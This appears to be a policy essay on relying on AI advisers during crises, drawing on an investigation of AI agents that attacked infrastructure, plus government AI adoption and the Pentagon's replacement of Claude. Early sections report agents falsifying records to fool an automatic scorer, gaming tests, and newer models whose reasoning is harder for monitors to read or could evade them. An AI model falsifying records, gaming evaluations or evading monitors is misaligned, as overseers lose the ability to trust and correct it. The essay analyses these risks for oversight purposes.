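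The model made serious mistakes. While preparing one chart, it missed a large amount of data, and the investigators did not notice for some time. It also reported nonexistent differences between two sets of records. When one agent used stolen credentials to submit malicious code with an innocent-looking description, the model's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second copy of the model, asked to review the episode, suggested that the first might have made it sound too worrying.

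METR found that the model often adopted the point of view of the agents whose records it was reading. The investigators found no case of the model deliberately misleading them, but could not rule it out. One investigator, in a post archived by The Code, said that they had no strong reason to expect sabotage, but that overseeing AI systems looked likely to get harder. Ordinary error is the better-supported explanation, though a summary that excuses the agents could still lead a minister to the wrong decision, whether or not the error was deliberate.

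Some errors came as much from the material as from the model. One recurring term in the messages was the name of an agent, usually one organising much of the work. The investigators thought it referred to a phase of the agents' project until their third visit, more than two weeks after the first.

The agents had also found ways to falsify the records, and METR found small examples in about 7 per cent of those it examined. These seemed to be tests, and were aimed at the automatic scorer rather than human investigators. METR found no large or subtle falsification, but acknowledged that a sufficiently successful one might leave no trace. OpenAI says in its technical report that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors finally see, while METR says that agents altered outputs in the records it read. The two may be referring to different logs, but a minister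 would need to know which ones her adviser had used.

METR still concluded that the investigation would have been completely infeasible in the time available without AI. An institution facing thousands of agents may have to either use an unreliable AI to read the evidence or leave most of it unread. In the blackout, officials could reduce the risk by asking the AI narrow questions, such as when each agent sent its first command, and checking the answers against the original logs. Asking it to explain what happened and why would be much riskier.

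Safety filters are another weakness that commercial models share. When Hugging Face staff submitted the attackers' commands to leading commercial models for analysis, the providers' filters blocked the requests because they could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. The company had to run GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that anyone can download, on its own computers. METR's investigators ran into similar filters until OpenAI gave them access without those restrictions. A ministry that buys AI advisers from two commercial providers could find that filters stop both from analyzing the evidence.

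### When a model's reasoning is harder to read

OpenAI and METR could reconstruct the agents' motives largely because the agents had written them down. Current models often work through a problem in text, called the chain of thought, before they act. This text can be incomplete or misleading, but the agents in July wrote openly about cheating and whether the attack was allowed. METR also found that they showed little interest in hiding their reasoning, even when they wanted to falsify records of their actions.

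OpenAI says the monitoring system it had in August would have caught the activity from the agents' reasoning and paged its security team more than a day before the break-in. A warning then would have been far more useful than an explanation six weeks later. But OpenAI was judging its own system, and its researchers had used hindsight to make the monitoring better at finding exactly this kind of behaviour. The system may still miss behaviour unlike July's attack.

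The reasoning of newer models may also contain less evidence of misbehavior. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra, its most capable model, in September 2026. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the model's documentation, which reports a "substantial decrease" in how well monitors can use its chain of thought. *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes OpenAI's explanation that when the model misbehaves, its reasoning contains less information that would reveal it. Monitorability fell in OpenAI's standard evaluations, only some of which encourage the model to evade monitoring.

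OpenAI's safety overview says that models of Astra's class could evade its monitors under adversarial conditions. The evidence comes largely from tests in which researchers told the model to try. OpenAI has seen no sign of messages hidden in ordinary text, and says that Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate safety and security restrictions overall. A model can therefore behave better on average and still be harder to investigate when it behaves badly. That is a bad tradeoff for the ministry, because it would need to investigate unusual failures.

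Fortune (2026) reports that Astra uses a "looped" design, which repeats part of its internal computation before producing text. Some safety researchers worry less about Astra itself than that other companies will copy the design and take it further, until people can no longer read any of a model's reasoning. They are predicting a trend from one company's choice, but if they are right, the agents in a future blackout may leave a log of their actions and almost no record of their reasons. The ministry's adviser would then have to guess at the agents' motives, which Hugging Face got wrong even after weeks of work.

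### Advisers that fail in different ways

Using models from different companies is the simplest way to reduce shared failures. A second provider may stay online when the first shuts down, and its models are less likely to protect the first provider's agents. Using a second provider helps less with shared errors. After allowing for accuracy and other features, Kim and colleagues found that coming from the same company raised models' agreement on wrong answers by only about two percentage points on one of two leaderboards and seven on the other. Most of the agreement above chance remained between models from different companies.

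GLM-5.2 was useful to Hugging Face because the company could run it without a provider's permission and without sending stolen credentials outside the company. The ministry should therefore look for advisers that differ in where they run and what rules limit them, as well as in who made them. It should also compare the advisers' past errors before assuming that those with different names will give different opinions.

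An older or less capable model might make a better second adviser than a leading one. Goel and colleagues found that small models correctly answered some questions that larger models still got wrong after training on correct answers. In another invented example, the ministry keeps its first adviser, which misleads in 30 per cent of crises, and must choose a second. A weaker model misleads in 40 per cent, but independently of the first, so both mislead together in 12 per cent. A stronger model misleads in only 30 per cent, but it and the first adviser mislead together in 25 per cent.

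Under the earlier rule for handling disagreements, the chance of disaster is 29.4 per cent with the weaker model and 31 per cent with the stronger one. The weaker model is the better choice, though it is barely better than having no adviser. It also disagrees with the first adviser in 46 per cent of crises, compared with 10 per cent for the stronger model, so officials would have to do the work themselves much more often.

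An old model may also be unable to read as much evidence as METR faced. A narrow tool can avoid that problem by not reading the evidence. For example, software that calculates how electricity flows through the grid could test whether the agents' commands would have caused the observed power cuts. It can't explain why the agents sent those commands, but a persuasive message from an agent has no effect on it.

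Evidence from sources other than AI can be even more independent. Repair crews can look at a substation, hospitals can measure their fuel, and an engineer can read a breaker's own clock. On 20 July, a comparison of stolen credentials connected the two companies' investigations without anyone needing to understand the agents' motives. These sources are slow and cover only part of a crisis, and an attacker may reach some of them. If the agents can control a substation, its digital records may be false too. The ministry needs at least a few instruments that are on a separate network or that somebody has to read in person.

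The remaining proposal is to test advisers for honesty before a crisis. This would catch some faults, but the agents in the July incident spent much of their effort working out how a test would score them, so an adviser might also behave differently when it recognises a test. An adviser's behaviour also depends on the instructions and software around the model. After the attack, OpenAI found that adding those used in its public ChatGPT product could make the models more than 100 times less likely to break into infrastructure during the same evaluation. The ministry should therefore test the version its officials will use, because a good result from one version is weak evidence about another with different instructions.

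Passing a test also rules out only fairly common failures. If an adviser gives no dishonest answers in 100 independent trials, it could still answer dishonestly about 3 per cent of the time under the same conditions. The rate could be much higher in a crisis unlike the trials.

A useful test would be to give the adviser records of real AI misconduct and ask it for a summary. METR has documented 44 incidents in which AI agents acted against their users' intentions, escaped from test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Evaluators could use unpublished incident records, alter some of the logs, and include cases in which the agents had done nothing wrong. The adviser would pass only if it described deception plainly, noticed the altered logs and did not accuse innocent agents, a standard that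 GPT-5.6 Sol's summary of the malicious code would not have met.

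## Who should build, own and test the tools

Somebody has to pay for a crisis-sensemaking tool, keep it running at all hours, and test it on cases its maker has not seen. One organisation does not have to do all of this. AI companies, governments, non-profits and open projects could each build such a tool, but each would be weak at a different part of the job. The entries below are rough judgements, and individual organisations differ a good deal.

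| | AI companies | Governments | Non-profits | Open or decentralised projects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power and skill | Most of both | Money, but few specialists | Some specialists, little computing power | Uneven, and often reliant on volunteers |
| Private data | Logs of their own systems | Secret files, and legal powers to demand more | Only what others share | Public data and users' contributions |
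| Incentives | Sales, and a wish to play down faults in AI | Public duty, mixed with politics | Their mission, and their donors' wishes | Users' interests, but little income |
| Public trust | Weak where their own products are involved | Weak among the government's opponents | Often better, if their funding is public | Outsiders can inspect the work |
| Service in a crisis | Staff on call, but the company can withdraw | Can order staff to work, but buys slowly | Few staff on call | Hard to switch off, but nobody has to repair it |

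When an AI company's agents are involved in a crisis, its logs may hold the decisive evidence, but the company also has the strongest reason to play down what the agents did. A government can demand evidence that nobody would volunteer, but if voters could blame it for a blackout, the opposition may not believe its explanation.

Some partnerships already divide the work. Google helped to build the transcription tool for Watch Duty, the wildfire app, but Watch Duty's own team decides what to tell the public. Testing is the weak point, because the figures on the tool's performance came from Google. People at the Future of Life Foundation, a non-profit that builds shared infrastructure, have worked on a "full epistemic stack", which would record where claims come from, what supports them and who has objected, for any application to use. Getting people to use such a system may be harder than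 building it. The foundation has also run a fellowship on AI for human reasoning.

### When computing power can replace engineers

Forethought expects automated research to change which builders have the advantage. In its account, the main obstacle to these tools in 2024 was the quality of AI models. By 2026, many useful tools could have run on existing models but mostly lacked someone to develop them. As AI systems take over research and programming, it expects organisations to be able to use computing power to get this work done. The scarce resources will then be computing power, people's trust, and ground truth for judging the results.

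This would remove an advantage that careful builders have today. A good tool for tracking misinformation currently needs editorial judgement and expertise, and Forethought thinks responsible organisations tend to have more of both. Anyone with enough money can buy computing power.

Forethought recommends collecting records of human judgement now, because people would still produce them slowly however many automated researchers were available. If the energy ministry had kept its duty officers' notes from five years of real incidents, it would own records that a rich company could not produce in a month.

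Ideally, the builder of an important tool would have a large budget and incentives that match the public interest. Forethought thinks such organisations may be hard to find. As a compromise, it suggests that well-funded organisations build the tools, while poorer ones with better incentives test them and publish the results. Testing could cost less than building, and a company that expects the public to read about its tool's faults has a reason to fix them.

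Forecasting already works roughly like this. Companies such as Cassi AI enter their systems on the Forecasting Research Institute's leaderboard, and the institute scores them. But scoring a forecast takes little work once the outcome is known. To test advice about a shutdown, an evaluator needs realistic records, officials' time, and experts who can agree on what good advice would have been.

Evaluators also depend on builders for access, as METR's investigators did when OpenAI's safety filters hindered their work. If a test stays the same for long, builders will optimise for it, so somebody has to keep paying for new, unpublished cases. An evaluator that depended on the builder's fees would also have a conflict of interest. The compromise is still good for crisis tools, provided governments pay for the testing and make evaluator access a condition of sale.

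### Open tools and who would pay for them

Buterin distrusts central control, so outside testing would not satisfy him if a few rich organizations still owned the tools. In *d/acc* he argues that proprietary projects find it harder to win public trust, and that they draw attention to which team is winning rather than to whether the technology will arrive in time to protect people.

Making the provenance tracer open would solve some of the ministry's problems. The grid operator and the telecoms firm could inspect it before agreeing to rely on it, and no supplier could withdraw it in the middle of a dispute. However, this would not make the cloud provider's logs available. Publishing a model lets other people run and test it, but doesn't make its reasoning easy to follow.

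Open tools are harder to fund because they have few ways of making money. Buterin has supported quadratic funding, which gives more matching money to projects with many small donors than to those with a few large ones. He accepts the criticism that it can become a popularity contest in which software that few people see gets nothing.

In Buterin's newer proposal, deep funding, jurors make small comparisons, such as which of two projects contributed more to a third and by how much. He thinks people are bad at valuing things as a whole, and cites a study in which people would pay about $80 to save birds, whether there were 2,000 or 200,000 of them. Each juror makes only a few comparisons, and anyone can submit an AI model that estimates the rest. The scheme then uses the combination of models that best fits the jurors' answers.

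Deep funding might work well for finding neglected software that crisis tools rely on. But it seems poorly suited to paying on-call engineers, who need a salary even in years when nothing breaks.

### Why governments lag

Government offices still have to adopt a good tool, whichever of these builders makes it. In *The AI Adoption Gap*, Vaintrob (2025) argued that the US federal government was falling behind private companies in using AI, and that the gap would probably widen. Private-sector job advertisements were four times as likely as public-sector ones to be related to AI. Agencies had too few technical staff, old computer systems and slow procurement, and officials who tried something new took a risk for little reward.

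Vaintrob sees risks in governments adopting AI too quickly as well as too slowly. Hasty adoption could let companies shape policy through the systems they supply, or put unreliable AI in charge of dangerous work. But an agency that moves slowly now may have to adopt AI far too fast later, when a crisis creates pressure to automate and leaves no time for testing. By then there may be fewer AI suppliers, with more power over their customers. If so, caution today could delay the agency's dependence on AI but make it worse.

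As a precaution, Vaintrob suggests preparing teams of AI experts whom the government could borrow in an emergency, and building alternatives to some government functions outside the government. A reader commenting on *The AI Adoption Gap* objected that officials would still have to adopt any outside solution during the crisis. Approval, purchasing and training might take as long as developing their own solution. This objection is strong for software that no official has used before, but weaker for experts who already have security clearance and have practised with the agency.

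Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) found that 41 agencies reported more than 3,600 uses of AI in 2025, up 69 per cent from 2024 and five times the 2023 figure. Clearer reporting rules probably explain some of the increase. Of the projects whose stage agencies reported, nearly 60 per cent were still pilots or not yet running.

Agencies' ability to judge AI systems has not kept up with their adoption of them. From the start of 2025, the government advertised only 160 full-time jobs that explicitly required AI expertise, and its staff cuts may have removed specialists it had just hired. Contractors helped develop 72 per cent of the fully deployed systems for which agencies gave details. For more than 85 per cent of the "high-impact" systems in use, agencies did not provide all the required information about precautions such as testing and monitoring.

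Many crisis advisers might not count as high-impact. The Biden administration's rules required agencies to report details of AI that controlled or significantly influenced outcomes affecting people's rights or safety. The Trump administration's rules cover AI that serves as the principal basis for an outcome. Between 2024 and 2025, agencies downgraded 32 uses, including systems that sort threats at FBI field offices. In more than half of these cases, they explained that the AI was not the principal basis for a decision. The energy ministry could say the same of its adviser, because the minister formally makes the decision.

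Budgeting is slow too, because US agencies start planning a year and a half before the financial year begins, when nobody knows what AI will be able to do by the time the money arrives. The Technology Modernization Fund, which pays for government technology of all kinds, is more flexible. It began with $250 million, later received another $1 billion, and has supported more than 60 projects at 34 agencies.

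### How the Pentagon replaced Claude

The US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, has used AI much more than most other parts of the government. In 2026 it had to replace a supplier that its classified work relied on.

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude, Anthropic's family of AI models, since 2024. In July 2025 the Department of Defense signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) recounts how the two sides fell out over the terms for a new platform called GenAI.mil. The department wanted permission for "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. It considered Claude too unreliable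 for lethal autonomous warfare, and argued that existing law had not anticipated the mass surveillance AI makes possible.

On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree or be declared a supply chain risk, a label that lets the department exclude a supplier from national security systems. He also warned that he might legally compel the company to provide Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. On 27 February, President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, but gave departments that already relied on them six months to do so. Hegseth told military contractors to end all business with the company.

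The department objected to a private company limiting what the military could lawfully do. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied in early March that the limits covered broad areas of use, not operational decisions, according to KIOS's *Pentagon labels AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026). Later that month Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated for the department, said in a court declaration that officials would have had to call Anthropic for an exception to one of the limits during an operation. The California court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any restriction on operational decisions beyond the limits. Whoever was right about the two uses, having to call a company for permission would be a real problem in a fast crisis.

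Before an agency loses an AI tool, it should know which of its work depends on the tool and what could replace it. Some civilian agencies had almost no time to adjust to losing Claude. The Office of Personnel Management, which handles federal employment, blocked it immediately. The health department announced that it would disable Claude, and on 2 March told staff to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives".

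The military's systems took much longer to move off Claude, which was part of the Maven Smart System, an intelligence platform run by Palantir that US forces used during the war with Iran. "This is not just Outlook where you could delete it from your desktop," Michael said, according to The Hans India's *Pentagon Flags Anthropic as Supply Chain Risk*. On 10 September, Michael said that the move was about 90 per cent complete and that Maven had switched months earlier, according to Vincent (2026), *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*.

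The six months had already passed when a spokesperson announced in October that the department had stopped using Anthropic's products, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*. TVN24's *Problemy Pentagonu z AI. "Nie można po prostu podłączyć i uruchomić"*, a Polish report on a BBC story, cites unnamed sources who said that the department had used Claude for intelligence work until the week before and that Claude had supported operations against Iran. These accounts suggest a less orderly move than Michael described, though the remaining use may have been his last 10 per cent. Lauren Kahn, a former defence official now at Georgetown University, told the BBC that the delay showed how hard such systems are to remove once an institution has integrated them.

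Michael says the change has gone very well, and that military users of Maven like newer versions of ChatGPT better than Claude and find xAI's Grok faster than both. He wrote the memo that justified excluding Anthropic, so he is not a neutral judge. But he also told reporters that depending on a single model had been a mistake regardless of the dispute, because any model can fall behind its competitors. The arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin said it expected little disruption because no part of its work relied on a single supplier.

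In August, the California court ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism. In September, an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the department's exclusion of Anthropic under a different law. That law does not require a bad motive, and the judges counted training a model to refuse certain tasks as manipulating the product, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026). The ruling does not bar Anthropic from working with the rest of the federal government, as ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) notes. Anthropic then asked for a rehearing, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting*.

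The customer's own political leaders ordered the removal of Anthropic's models. Anthropic never switched anything off, and the California court found that the company could not access, change or shut down its models once they were running on the department's systems. If the energy ministry planned only for a bankrupt or hostile supplier, it would miss the possibility that its own political leaders could order a tool removed.

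A customer that doesn't control the model it uses also risks having its requests refused. In 2025, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's requests. Anthropic and its partners changed the arrangement, and nothing in the court's record suggests that the agency was unhappy with the result. During an outbreak, though, even a fix made quickly might come too late.

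The Pentagon needed more than seven months to replace Claude, although it signed agreements with Google, xAI and OpenAI during the dispute. The minister in the blackout has three days. The military never had to work without Claude at short notice, so the case doesn't show how well it would have managed. The case also provides little evidence about dependence on AI in general. One official told Vincent that staff now had to run work through AI at least once before bringing it to the official's office, partly to make them learn. That rule would still apply after a change of supplier.

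### Tools that help a small group gain power

Anthropic's restrictions were partly a safeguard against misuse by a government, but a weak one. Hegseth told the company that the department had many other vendors, none of which had raised such concerns. A safeguard in one supplier's contract lasts only until the customer switches suppliers. It also lets an unelected company decide how a state may use its power, which was the department's complaint.

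Forethought worries that crisis tools could help people plan schemes that benefit themselves at everyone else's expense. For example, plotters might use a crisis simulator to predict how judges, generals and broadcasters would react to a coup.

Forethought also worries that the tools may keep improving as people spend more on computing power. The richest users could then outmanoeuvre everyone else and use what they gain to stay ahead. Suppose that on the ministry's budget a tool correctly predicts a rival's next move 60 per cent of the time, and that each tenfold increase in computing power adds five percentage points. A group that spends 100 times as much would be right 70 per cent of the time. If the predictions are independent, the ministry has about an 8 per cent chance of getting five moves in a row right, while the group has about 17 per cent. If the tool stopped improving beyond ten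 times the ministry's budget, the group's chance would fall to about 12 per cent.

Giving everyone the same software would not close this gap, because the group's advantage comes from its spending. Private data would add to that advantage. Forethought still favours broad distribution, because it is harder to spread a convenient account of events or exploit what others don't know when many people can get a similar analysis. Its best guess is that developing the tools will do more good than harm overall, but it calls this a judgement worth revisiting.

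Power could also shift within a government without anyone plotting it. Vaintrob points out that an agency that masters AI first can handle more work and so take on more responsibility. If the energy ministry has a good AI adviser and the parliamentary committee supervising it has none, the committee will find it hard to challenge the ministry's account of the blackout.

How widely to share a tool should depend on what it can do and what data it holds. A provenance tracer, or a forecaster that answers questions about public events, should be available to almost anyone. The ministry should restrict its simulator, which contains details of the grid's weak points that an attacker would want. But it should let an independent auditor and committee members from several parties see the results and a log of who asked what. Although plotters could use a private tool instead, officials who know that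 someone outside their chain of command will read their questions may hesitate to ask how voters would react to a postponed election.

### What a public buyer could require

A government has the most influence over a supplier before it signs the contract. It could start by asking for a published track record that includes the tool's mistakes. The supplier should date every forecast and sort the results by type of event, so that good scores on storms can't hide bad ones on incidents involving AI. If publication would reveal secrets, an auditor could check the results privately.

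The buyer should choose and pay the auditor, and the auditor should be free to publish its findings without the supplier's approval. The Pentagon's arrangement is a partial precedent. The department and outside cloud providers tested each new Claude model before approving it, and Anthropic neither ran nor supervised the evaluation. Deployed versions of Claude do not change on their own, so approval can apply to one version. Any replacement would need a new test, and the supplier should not be able to switch versions during an emergency.

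A second supplier helps keep the service running, even if its model shares some of the first one's errors. Suppose that in any crisis each supplier has a 2 per cent chance of failing, and each data centre 3 per cent. A ministry with one supplier would lose its tool in about 4.9 per cent of crises. Adding a second supplier in the same data centre would reduce that only to about 3 per cent, because a data centre failure would still stop both. Putting the second supplier in a separate data centre would reduce it to about 0.24 per cent, if the failures are independent.

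The ministry should own its data even if it rents the model. The supplier should be able to export reports, past forecasts, officials' corrections and the instructions that shape the tool's answers in a form that a competitor can use. The contract should also specify which uses the supplier may refuse, and who can approve an exception at night. Anthropic repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier. A public buyer should require the supplier to provide such help and to continue the service until any current emergency is over.

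The last requirement is a tested fallback. The ministry is responsible for most of this, but the contract can require the supplier to take part in drills in which the tool fails without warning.

These terms cost money, and Vaintrob warns that agencies will drop burdensome safeguards in a crisis. Small countries could share the cost of audits and a second supplier. If the ministry can't afford everything, it should start with the fallback and the exportable data, because both would still be useful if every supplier failed or the ministry's own government banned one. It could test both on a normal working day by switching off the main tool at nine and asking for two briefings by noon, one from another tool using only the exported data and one from duty officers working by hand.
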